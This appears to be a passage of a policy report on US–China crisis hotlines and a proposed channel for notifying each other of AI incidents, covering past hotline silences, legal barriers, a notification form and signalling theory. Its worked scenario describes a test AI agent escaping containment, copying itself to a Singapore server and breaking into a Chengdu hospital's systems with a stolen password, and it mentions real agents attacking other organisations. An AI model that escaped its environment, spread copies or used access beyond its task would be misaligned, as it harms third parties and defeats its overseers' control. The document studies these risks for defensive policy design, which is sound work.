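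Clinton and Jiang spoke on the night of 14 May, about a week after the bombing, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An American government statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute called the delay "inexplicable". The delay mattered because crowds throwing rocks had trapped the US ambassador in his embassy, and Clinton wanted Jiang's help in restraining them.

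On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a Chinese base. China held the 24 crew members there for 11 days. Pacific Forum (2022) says Chinese officials were silent for 24 hours, but two American participants remember a shorter silence. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, recalls that the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, got his first meeting at 7 p.m. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026), Prueher remembers an urgent call from the foreign ministry at about 9 p.m.

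China's foreign minister at the time puts the collision at 9.07 a.m. (Tang, 2009, *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*). The silence therefore lasted between 10 and 12 hours. The unanswered calls were ordinary ones from an embassy to a ministry, and Pacific Forum says nobody used the leaders' hotline.

While Prueher was waiting, the US Pacific Command posted a statement about the collision on its website, six hours after it happened. Tang complained that the statement did not mention the missing Chinese pilot, and Johnson recalls that Chinese officials resented the public announcement and thought the matter should be handled at a much higher level. A government that cannot reach its counterpart will be tempted to make a public statement, which can make their first conversation harder.

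On 5 August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks between defence officials, and maritime talks over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan earlier that month, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022). Politico reported the same day that senior Chinese officers had not returned calls from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley. South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US* notes that Politico's report relied on three unnamed people.

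Some later reports, including the one UA.News relays, claim that China suspended the hotline. They probably confuse the hotline with the cancelled meetings. South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* reported at the time that the direct lines still existed but China had not answered them. Elmgren and Koh agree that nobody formally suspended the defence link.

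A US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the American coast on 4 February 2023. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense, testified five days later that the Pentagon had requested a call between Defense Secretary Austin and the Chinese defence minister immediately after the shooting, and that China had declined it (Ratner (2023), in *Statement by Ely S. Ratner*). The Chinese defence ministry confirmed the refusal, saying the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* instead describes phones ringing in empty rooms for several hours. That description may come from an older remark by Kurt Campbell, an adviser to President Biden, which Pacific Forum had quoted seven months earlier.

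A phone apparently rang unanswered in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, who then advised the head of the US Navy, told the Associated Press that "it just rang". The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, neither side seems to have used the defence link.

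The best-known success came in the autumn of 2020. American officials learned, partly through unofficial talks between retired officers and scholars, that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the defence link to call his Chinese counterpart, who took the call. Milley reportedly promised to call ahead if the United States ever planned to attack.

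### Silence as a signal, or officials without authority

Ratner told the Senate that China opens and closes its channels to show pleasure or displeasure with the United States. Freeman and McFarland describe a related Chinese suspicion that a reliable hotline would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, and so might encourage them to keep doing so when Beijing wants them to leave. Some Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Michael Green, an Asia adviser in two US administrations, told The Christian Science Monitor for its article *US-China conundrum* that China's military had never been interested in these channels.

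The other explanation is that the person who answers the phone is not allowed to say anything of substance. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but did not. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Prueher thought the Chinese hierarchy wanted a shared plan before anyone began talking.

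Tang's memoir supports this for 2001. He writes that the central leadership set out how to handle the collision, and that the ministry followed its instructions when it met Prueher that day. Johnson had the impression that the leadership did not delegate at all, because progress almost stopped when Jiang left for Latin America. But Tang recalls that before leaving on 4 April, Jiang put Hu Jintao, then the vice-president, in charge and told the foreign ministry to manage the matter. Tang met Prueher the same day. So someone had authority, although perhaps not enough to settle the wording of an apology.

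The ministry also had limited authority within China. It promised American diplomats access to the crew on the second day, but the officers holding the crew made them wait until late on the third. A civilian office that accepts an AI warning could also have trouble getting the armed forces to cooperate.

The two explanations predict different patterns of silence. If officials are waiting for instructions, they should respond after some hours or a day, once the leaders have met, which fits 2001 and 2009. If the leaders are sending a signal, the silence should last until talking would do them less political harm, and they may well talk to others in the meantime. The 1999 and 2023 cases fit this second explanation. In 1999, Jiang spoke to Yeltsin over the Moscow–Beijing hotline on 10 May, four days before he spoke to Clinton. In 2023, the ministry announced its refusal and gave a political reason.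 The Pelosi visit fits too, since Beijing cancelled meetings that week as an open reprisal.

Both explanations can be true of the same crisis. Junior officials may be silent at first because they have no orders, and leaders may then decide to prolong the silence. But an older story complicates the explanation that junior officials stay silent for lack of orders. In 1969, during border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to reach Mao Zedong by hotline. The Chinese operator told him, "You are a revisionist, therefore I will not connect you". Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, later told President Richard Nixon that the operator had acted without orders, so a junior official could apparently refuse a foreigner safely without asking superiors.

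The United States also withholds contact to show displeasure. It cancelled Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing in the week of the balloon.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If officials don't answer because they lack authority, their governments could authorize them in advance, at least to accept a message and pass it on. If leaders choose silence as a signal, no procedure will make them answer, and the sender's best hope is a written message that informs them without needing a reply.

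### What went with use, and what with silence

| Channel | What it carries | Who answers | How fast | Use in calm periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 hotline | Written messages between leaders | Operators, who pass them on | Minutes to deliver | Hourly tests |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Notifications in fixed formats | Duty officers at any hour | Receipt confirmed the next day in 2016 | About six treaty notifications a day until 2023 |
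| US–China leaders' hotline | Conversations between presidents | The president, if he agrees to talk | No known crisis use | Little known |
| Defense Telephone Link | Calls between senior defence officials | A named official, after a written reply | Reply due within 24 hours | Test calls and greetings |
| Maritime talks | Discussion of past encounters | Delegations of officers | Not built for emergencies | Two meetings in 2026 |
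| OSCE and UN directories | Names and addresses | Whoever the government listed | Depends on the contact | Test messages |

The busiest channels carry written messages that a duty officer can accept without deciding anything, while the least used ones need a senior person to agree to a conversation. The defence link worked well for greetings and test calls but often failed when the subject was serious, so using a line in calm periods seems to matter less than one might expect. Regular traffic may help only if it resembles crisis traffic. Handling missile notices every day gives officers practice for an urgent one, but replying to holiday wishes does not prepare anyone to deal with a collision at sea.

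These patterns support only limited conclusions, because the American–Soviet lines differ from the American–Chinese ones in almost everything, not only format. Washington and Moscow each feared that the other could destroy it within hours. Hu Bo of Peking University, cited by Freeman and McFarland, argues that China cannot risk the same openness because it is the weaker military power. If mutual fear explains how the American–Soviet lines performed, using a teleprinter with China would not produce the same results.

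There are also very few cases, so an apparent explanation for Beijing's silence could be a coincidence. Since 1998, American officials are publicly known to have sought urgent contact with Beijing in 1999, 2001, 2009, 2020, 2022 and 2023. Only the 2020 contact went smoothly, and only in that case was Beijing not already blaming Washington for something that had just happened. This pattern suggests that Chinese grievance explains the silence. But if grievance were irrelevant and the one smooth contact fell at random among the six cases, there would still be a one-in-six chance of it falling on the case without a grievance. With five unrelated features to choose from, each absent in a single case, the chance that at least one would be absent only in the smooth case is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 per cent.

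Secrecy also skews the sample, because refused calls are more likely to become public than calls that prevent a crisis, which may stay secret for decades. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. Nearly all the known attempts also went from Washington to Beijing, so there is little evidence about how American officials would treat an urgent Chinese call.

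An AI warning could resemble either kind of case. If an American company's agent has shut down a Chinese hospital, American officials will be calling about harm their own side caused, as in 1999, and Chinese officials may want to make them wait. But if Chinese officials think the agent is the first move of an attack, they will badly want to know what the United States intends, as in 2020.

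## From a company's report to a message to the other government

Suppose officials in Washington have decided to warn Beijing about the agent in the Chengdu hospital. They still have to turn a company's report, written in English for an American agency and possibly full of trade secrets, into a message they can send. Before a technician in Chengdu can act, somebody has to receive the report, check it, confirm that the law allows sharing it abroad, remove anything a rival or a hacker could use, get political approval, translate it, send it, obtain an acknowledgement and get the warning to the hospital. As of December 2026, neither government is known to have published a procedure for this handover.

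### The handover

No federal office has the job of receiving AI incident reports. A company would most likely report to CAISI, because its engineers probably know people there if it is one of the companies whose advanced models CAISI evaluates. Asia Society notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to these evaluations. Meta is not on that list. A report might instead go to California's emergency office or, from January, to New York or Illinois, none of which has to pass it on. CAISI has no publicly known duty officer for nights and weekends.

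Someone then has to judge whether the report is right and how much worse the incident could get. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but in April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI's expertise is also in testing what a model could do, whereas investigating an incident means finding out what one copy of it did. Only the company has those logs, so its engineers will do most of the triage. CAISI can still press them on points they may have skipped, such as whether other copies are running.

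American law does not forbid a warning to China, but it gives a cautious official reasons to wait. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises it, and no known statute expressly authorises disclosure to a foreign government during an AI incident. The June executive order also set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. If CAISI draws on that process, part of its assessment may be classified, and only certain officials can release classified information to a foreign government.

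A company that wants to write to the hospital directly could also worry about export rules. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used them in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because it feared adversaries would get round the model's safeguards. A lawyer might reasonably ask whether the company needs a licence to explain how an agent got round its restrictions.

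Chinese officials and companies also face limits on what they can send abroad. The Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, so the hospital would need approval before emailing its logs to the FBI. Rules from 2021 bar people from sharing details of unpublished software flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. No known rule specifies who may approve sending a company's incident report abroad.

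Both governments could deal with most of this in advance. Companies could consent to their government sharing a short list of facts, and each government could give its duty officers standing permission to send only those facts. Lawyers would then argue once about the list instead of about each message.

Some details in a report would help an attacker as much as the hospital. Suppose the agent got in through an unpublished flaw in a booking program that American hospitals also use. The hospital in Chengdu wants to know about the flaw, but telling the Chinese government before the maker has repaired it puts every other user at risk. The sender can often avoid this risk by naming the machine to disconnect and explaining why later, although people act less readily on advice they don't understand. Trade secrets are easier to handle because the hospital doesn't need to know how the agent was trained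 or how the test was designed. It only needs to know what traces to look for in its logs.

No public document names the American official who can approve the message, and several people have a claim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks but has only a small staff for them. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency (NSA) to insist on a major role in assessing models. The White House cyber office has tried to become the lead agency, though Trump has since replaced its director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two cabinet members closest to the matter, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, also disagree about China. KJZZ describes Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as in favour of selling American chips to China, and Bessent as more hawkish. If both had to approve the message on a weekend, getting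 their approval could take longer than all the technical work.

The obvious remedy is to tie approval to the grade of the message. A duty officer could send technical notes without further approval, an urgent warning would need approval from one named senior official or a deputy, and only a call between leaders would need the president's approval.

Translation takes less time, but mistakes in it can do damage. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a hurried translation of an assurance that an intrusion was "a safety problem, not a security attack" could lose the distinction. Fixed fields with agreed wording in both languages would leave only a few sentences to translate during a crisis.

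Officials then need a way to send the message. In November, Bessent still described a direct channel for alerts as a goal of the new dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Until it opens, officials would have to go through their embassies, phone someone they know, or use a hotline meant for presidents or generals.

The sender needs two replies. One should come within minutes and confirm that a person has opened the message. The other should say which office now has it and what that office has done, because a foreign ministry can confirm receipt of a warning and never pass it on.

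Delivery is the least developed step. Chinese rules set deadlines of minutes or hours for passing a hospital's report up to Beijing, but no known rule sets a deadline for passing a foreign warning down to a hospital. The Foreign Ministry would have to find the right office at the CAC, which would contact the province, which would then contact the hospital. The police might already be at the hospital while this was happening.

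### Who would sit at each end

Stephen Wu, the fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, also asked who would be at each end of the line. Elmgren and Koh give the most specific answer. On the American side, they would have the State Department lead and CAISI supply the technical knowledge. State already runs the American end of the nuclear notification centres and has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which they expect to deal with models that are good at hacking. They suggest an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, they would pair the Foreign Ministry with the CAC or let the CAC lead. In either case, the CAC would take part under its state name rather than its Party name.

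Of the two Chinese hosts, the CAC looks like the better recipient, with the Foreign Ministry copied in. Asia Society judges that the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank and budget to direct the CAC or the police. A diplomat who receives a warning can only ask others to act. Elmgren and Koh value the CAC as a host that could get messages to technical staff without sending them up the political chain first. That may be optimistic, given how long Chinese officials have waited for instructions in past crises, but the CAC can at least reach the provincial cyberspace offices.

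Neither pairing includes the police, who would hold the hospital's report if the authorities had designated its network as critical infrastructure. The police were also missing from a recent precedent, the 2025 dialogue with Britain. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department chaired the Chinese side, joined by the CAC and officials responsible for planning, science and industry, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

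*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* names two technical bodies instead: the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a network of institutes and would have no staff to cover a night shift. The paper also proposes that developers from both countries review incidents together. Joint review might work months after an incident, but American companies are unlikely to show Chinese rivals a failure that has just happened.

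Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue rather than a desk. The two governments would introduce it in phases and appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. Participants would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue would not provide someone to answer the telephone at night, but participants could decide in advance what that person should do.

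In his Lawfare proposal, Ruhl would accept either a dedicated line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Using an existing line would be quicker because it needs no new equipment, but Elmgren and Koh object that the people staffing those lines could not judge how serious an AI incident was. Ruhl also suggests that each government could tell the other about major training runs and new military AI systems. These messages would give duty officers regular practice, though a company may consider the date of a training run secret.

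These proposals are mostly compatible, and two governments could adopt Elmgren and Koh's desks, Godek and Elmgren's forum and Ruhl's written agreement together. Asia Society's analysis gives reasons to doubt that they will do so quickly. In both countries, the people who understand the models are not the people with authority. According to the analysis, a layered arrangement will probably take at least one to two years.

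Accounts of the first round of talks in Geneva disagree on who counts as an expert. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society thinks that generalists staffed the American side too, and blames this for the dialogue's collapse when the administration changed. Both describe the same American delegation, led by one official from the White House and one from the State Department. Whichever account is right, an incident desk would need different staff, who can read a company's logs at any hour.

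The administration's new Super Intelligence Force has no known role in the channel. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None comes from the State Department or the Commerce Department. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the force will consult, which include religious organisations and AI companies but no foreign governments.

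The Force could still improve the American end of the channel. Its charter requires it to review how the government receives reports of breaches and hacks and to recommend improvements under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Force's report is due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The report could recommend a single night desk for AI incidents without waiting for Congress. But the Force would be a poor host for the channel itself, because Beijing would have good reason to be wary of technical advice from the head of American intelligence.

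### A Friday night in December

This case and its durations are invented, except for durations taken from a real incident or a legal deadline. At 9 p.m. in San Francisco on Friday 11 December 2026, an agent that an American company is testing gets out of its test environment and enters the network of the hospital in Chengdu through a rented server in Singapore. It is midnight in Washington and 1 p.m. on Saturday in Chengdu. The hours below count from this moment.

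The company does not know that a copy of the agent is also running on the Singapore server. At hour 20 that copy will use a stolen password to get into the hospital's pharmacy system, and nurses will lose access to patients' prescriptions. By about hour 24, officials in Beijing will have concluded that a foreign state attacked the hospital.

Under the rules of December 2026, Beijing learns of the intrusion quickly. The appointment system stops at hour 1. The authorities have designated the system critical infrastructure, so the hospital tells the police and the health authorities within an hour. By hour 3 the system has been down for two hours, which makes the incident "major" under the draft thresholds, and at about hour 4 the national police and the CAC know of it. They have a server address in Singapore but don't know who is behind the intrusion.

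At hour 2, a monitoring tool alerts the company. Its staff take five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, as OpenAI's did in July. At hour 12, an engineer finds the hospital's address in the agent's logs. This is a generous assumption, since OpenAI took nine days to realise that it had attacked Hugging Face.

The company probably has no duty to tell any American authority. Nobody has died or been injured, so California's law could apply only through its clause on deception, and even then the company would have 15 days to report. The New York and Illinois laws take effect three weeks later. If the company has signed the European code, it might have to report within days, but to the AI Office in Brussels.

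The company decides to tell Washington anyway. Its lawyers approve an email to CAISI by hour 16, which is 4 p.m. on Saturday in Washington, and somebody opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday, hour 57. CAISI's staff spend Monday on the phone with the company. Government lawyers take until Tuesday afternoon to decide what officials may share, and the officials spend the rest of the day removing sensitive details. On Wednesday the State Department, the Treasury, the White House and the intelligence agencies all want to read the text. The Foreign Ministry in Beijing acknowledges the translated message late on Thursday morning, local time, and the news reaches the hospital at 5 p.m.

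The best proposed design would combine Elmgren and Koh's hosts with definitions already agreed in a standing dialogue. The version timed here adds night staff at both ends, a requirement that the company telephone within an hour of making the connection, and standing permission for duty officers to send a one-page form.

| Step | Rules of December 2026 | Best proposed design |
| --- | --- | --- |
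| Company finds out that its agent is in the hospital | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Report reaches someone who reads it | 45 hours | 1 hour |
| Technical triage | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Legal authority to share abroad | 20 hours | None, settled in advance |
| Removal of secrets and exploitable detail | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Political clearance | 24 hours | 30 minutes |
| Translation | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
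| Sending and acknowledgement | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| Delivery to the hospital | 6 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| **Total** | **124 hours** | **17 hours** |
| Compared with the pharmacy failure at hour 20 | 104 hours late | 3 hours early |

The line itself accounts for only three of the 124 hours. Because it is the weekend, the email waits 41 hours for someone to open it, but the same incident on a weekday would still take 83 hours. Legal review and political approval together take 44 hours. The 48-hour window in *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would be far better, but a government could meet it comfortably and still send its warning a day after the pharmacy had failed.

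In the better design, most of the remaining time passes inside the company. If the engineer needs 16 hours instead of 12 to find the hospital's address, the warning arrives at hour 21, after the pharmacy has failed. The government's part of the handover takes only four hours, so improving it can't recover much of the lost time.

A question from Beijing could get the warning to the hospital sooner. The CAC knows about the intrusion by hour 4. Suppose that at hour 5 it sends Washington the server address and the account names the intruder used, and asks whether they belong to an American system. The American duty officer phones the night contacts at the large developers. At one of them, an engineer is already trying to explain the alert from hour 2, and matches the address by hour 7. Washington replies at hour 8, and the hospital hears at hour 9.5, seven and a half hours sooner than in the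 table. This works only if someone in Washington has the night numbers and Beijing allows American officials to show the addresses to private companies.

The company should also call the hospital directly at hour 12. But an employee may reasonably suspect fraud if an American stranger calls on a Sunday morning and asks her to disconnect the pharmacy system. A government can at least vouch for the caller in its message. In Australia, where language was no obstacle, staff took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email.

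In the reverse case, a Chinese company's test agent breaks into a hospital in Ohio at 9 p.m. on a Friday in Hangzhou, which is 8 a.m. in Ohio. The hospital may call the FBI or CISA that morning but does not have to, because the federal cyber reporting rule is not yet in force. The Chinese company probably has no duty to report harm that happened only abroad. If it reports anyway, the four-hour and one-hour deadlines could in principle get the news to the CAC within five hours, much faster than any process in Washington, but the message to the US government may then wait for a senior leader's approval. Once sent, the message should be easier to receive, since the State Department has staff on duty at all hours and it is a working day. Getting the hospital to act on it may be harder, because American officials can generally only advise a private hospital to disconnect a system, whereas Chinese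 officials can order a hospital to do so. The outage would also be on the local news by lunchtime, and members of Congress might blame China before Beijing had found out whose agent it was.

### The notification form

A notification has to be shorter than the company's report and different in content. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the European code requires companies to describe the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause. The notification can leave the root cause for later. Under the short bilateral proposal, it would include a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. The card is usually public already for a released model, but sharing one for an unreleased model would reveal what the company most wants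 to protect.

The form below shows the invented case as Washington might send it 15 hours and 15 minutes after the agent entered the hospital's network.

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | No. 1, first notice, urgent warning. Sent 12 December 2026, 20:15 UTC | |
| Sender | State Department duty officer, with a CAISI engineer on the same number | |
| What happened | From about 05:00 UTC a test agent entered a hospital network in Chengdu and deleted appointment records | Known |
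| Who ran it | A private American company, by accident | Known |
| Government involvement | None found; checks continue | Estimated, 95% |
| Continuing? | Main test stopped at 12:30 UTC | Known |
| | A copy may still be running on a server in Singapore | Estimated, 30% |
| What it can reach | The hospital's office network | Known |
| | Possibly the pharmacy system, with a stolen password | Estimated, 60% |
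| How to recognise it | Two server addresses, one account name, times of entry | Known |
| Please do now | Disconnect the pharmacy system from the office network; change its passwords; keep all logs | |
| Other countries told | Singapore, 20:00 UTC | Known |
| May be shared with | Chinese authorities and the hospital | |
| Next message | By 02:15 UTC on 13 December, to update or withdraw this one | |

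The message has two fields that the company's report lacks. The first covers government involvement, which may be what Beijing most wants to know. It is also the hardest field for the duty officer to check, since nobody can ask every intelligence agency on a Saturday afternoon whether it was involved in the test. If the officer is 95 per cent sure that none was, saying so is safer than a flat denial that later proves wrong. The second field promises another message and gives the recipient a time to wait for, which could matter if somebody in Beijing is arguing for retaliation.

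The form omits the company's name. Chinese officials may ask for it, and the company could agree to give it, but the hospital can protect its pharmacy without it. Withholding the name also makes companies less afraid to report. It will stay private only temporarily, since an incident of this size will become public.

Perset and colleagues designed the OECD's common fields so that countries could share a reporting approach and still respond in their own ways. These fields would suit the period after an incident, when officials want to compare many cases. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on the same framework and two other schemes for a US–China form, but officials would have to add the fields needed in an emergency.

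### Drills

Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry regular non-emergency messages so that it stays in working order. The title of a commentary by Kelly and colleagues similarly calls for "a habit of talking". Experience with past hotlines suggests that practice has to resemble a real emergency, so exchanging greetings on public holidays is not enough.

Each government could begin with drills of its own, without an agreement. In an American drill, a company would call CAISI without notice on a Saturday evening and report an invented escape. Observers would time each step until an approved message in Chinese was ready to send. The first attempt would probably go badly, but it would be useful because its timings would replace the guesses in the table above. China could run the same drill from a provincial cyberspace office, and a second one that starts at the Foreign Ministry and ends when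 a real hospital confirms which machine it would disconnect.

A joint drill should test how officials ask questions as well as how they send warnings. It might include a message with a deliberate error, to see whether the recipient calls back. Every page would need to carry the word "exercise" in both languages, so that officials in either capital don't mistake a simulated agent escape for a real one.

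### Whether to repair domestic reporting first

One could reasonably argue for fixing the reporting rules before building the channel. If companies do not have to tell Washington about their agents, Washington will have little to send, and the channel may even do harm. Beijing could take silence as a sign that an intrusion did not come from an American company, even though nobody had asked the companies. Asia Society's warning about a channel without a process behind it also supports this argument.

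Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but they would still start work on a channel now because negotiating one takes time, AI risks are growing quickly, and a voluntary line needs few resources. Setting up two duty desks and agreeing on a form would take some staff and a few meetings, whereas a federal reporting duty needs an act of Congress. The two tasks also involve different people, so delaying the channel would not speed up domestic reporting.

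The worked case adds another reason to start with the channel. Victims already report incidents in China, and many in the United States will have to from 2027 if the federal cyber rule takes effect. The two governments would therefore have incidents to ask each other about from the channel's first day, even if developers reported nothing. Answers could still give false reassurance, but careful wording can limit that danger. For example, "We have asked six companies and four have replied" would give Beijing much more information than "not ours".

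There is little public information about timing. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reported that nobody had explained what they were or when the two sides would negotiate them. If officials can do only one thing before the rest is ready, each government should give the other a phone number that someone answers day and night.

That would not make domestic repair less urgent. The twelve hours from escape to discovery are an assumption, and the Medicare break-in went undiscovered for up to 54 days. With a delay that long, the timelines in both columns of the table would end long after the pharmacy had failed.

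### Two countries or more

Elmgren and Koh prefer a channel between only the United States and China because those two countries lead in frontier AI, and because each additional member brings its own political aims and slows coordination. They would let others join later. A two-country agreement is also easier to keep narrow, and fewer governments would learn the details of an unrepaired flaw.

But incidents can also affect countries other than the United States and China. In the invented case, the quickest way to protect the pharmacy is to switch off a server in Singapore, which neither Washington nor Beijing can do. In the real cases of 2026, Australia was a victim, and a US–China line would not have helped it. The next country to find an American or Chinese AI agent in its hospitals may have fewer people to deal with it than Australia had.

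Negotiations over who runs a single worldwide centre could take years, and its duty officers would still need contacts in each country. China prefers the United Nations and is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which the Trump administration seems unlikely to join given its hostility to global regulation.

Governments could get much of the benefit without creating a new organisation. Washington and Beijing could publish their notification form for anyone to use, and keep only the line and the agreed responses between themselves. They could also agree that either may warn an affected third country at once, without the other's permission, and should record the warning on the form. Many governments already have a contact in the UN's cyber directory, so an American duty officer who needed to reach Singapore at night would at least have a number to call.

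## Whether a warning will be sent honestly and believed

In the invented notification about the Chengdu hospital, Washington tells Beijing that a private company's test went wrong and that it is 95 per cent sure no American agency took part. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose might send the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' descriptions of the channel, and neither includes a way for the recipient to check a claim.

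### What each party stands to lose

A company that finds its agent in a foreign hospital can report it or hope that nobody notices. Reporting may bring lawsuits, lost customers and a halt to testing, at a total cost of *R*. Keeping quiet costs more, *C*, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability *q*. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet when

*qC* < *R*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest report costs $20 million and exposure after a cover-up costs $100 million. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. Adding California's maximum fine of $1 million to the cost of exposure lowers that threshold only to 19.8 per cent. Reducing the cost of an honest report to $5 million lowers it to 5 per cent, which is an argument for giving first reports some legal protection. The chance of exposure can be small, as the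 Medicare case suggests.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects that voluntary information-sharing between AI developers and the federal government will probably be insufficient as the companies have more to lose from being transparent (CNAS, 2025).

The sending government has secrets to protect, and a warning reveals what an American agent can break into and that its developer could not contain it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that if a US-led project stopped training because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the US government should tell China and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities. That evidence would be the most convincing part of the message, but also the part a rival would most want. Officials may also prefer not to question companies too closely, so that they can truthfully say they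 know of no American agent in a Chinese network.

The danger for the receiving government is that "the AI did it" becomes a standard excuse. Melanie Sisson of Brookings warns in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the country under attack might struggle to tell whether a rival had ordered an autonomous system's action. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that another state's intentions are harder to read because the same models serve civilian and military purposes. A government that accepts the excuse too easily may invite more "accidents". A government may also believe a warning privately but reject it in public, because a grievance is useful in other negotiations.

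Yet an implausible explanation can be true. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had made the mistake, according to a CNN investigation cited in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the error. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington could have explained the mistake honestly, but few people in Beijing would have believed it.

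### What a costless message can convey

The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender tells a less informed recipient only a range within which the truth lies. Messages can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

For example, suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Beijing wants its response to match the severity, while Washington wants Beijing's response to be 10 points milder. Each government's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. If Beijing took exact figures at face value, Washington would report a 70 as a 60. Beijing would learn to add 10, Washington would subtract more, and the figures would no longer be informative.

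Washington can still credibly send one of two broad messages, "below 70" or "70 or above". Beijing responds to each with the average of its range, 35 or 85. At a severity of exactly 70, Washington wants a response of 60, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. It prefers 35 for anything milder and 85 for anything worse, so it has no reason to lie in those cases either. If the two governments' preferred responses were only 2 points apart, as many as five grades would work. If they were 25 or more points apart, Beijing would learn nothing from any message. This favours a few broad alert grades over a precise severity score.

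Whether an intrusion was accidental is a harder subject for costless messages, because guilty and innocent governments want the same response: no retaliation. By Bayes' rule, the recipient should revise its belief as follows:

odds of accident after the message = odds before × Pr(message | accident) / Pr(message | attack).

If Washington would say "accident" 95 per cent of the time whether or not the incident was one, the message should not change Beijing's estimate of whether it was an accident. Beijing needs a signal that Washington would be much less likely to send if it were lying.

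### Costs that a liar would avoid

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words credible. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops before anyone responds, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders sometimes do bluff, which he treats as a puzzle.

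Fearon was writing about leaders who want to show that their threats and commitments are serious, whereas a government reporting an accident wants to show that it means no harm. His reasoning still applies if the signal hurts a liar more than an honest government. Washington could tie its hands by promising publicly that outside investigators will see the company's records by a certain date. The promise would do little harm to an honest government but could ruin a dishonest one. Spending money is less persuasive, because a government that had planned an attack could afford to cancel a few test runs.

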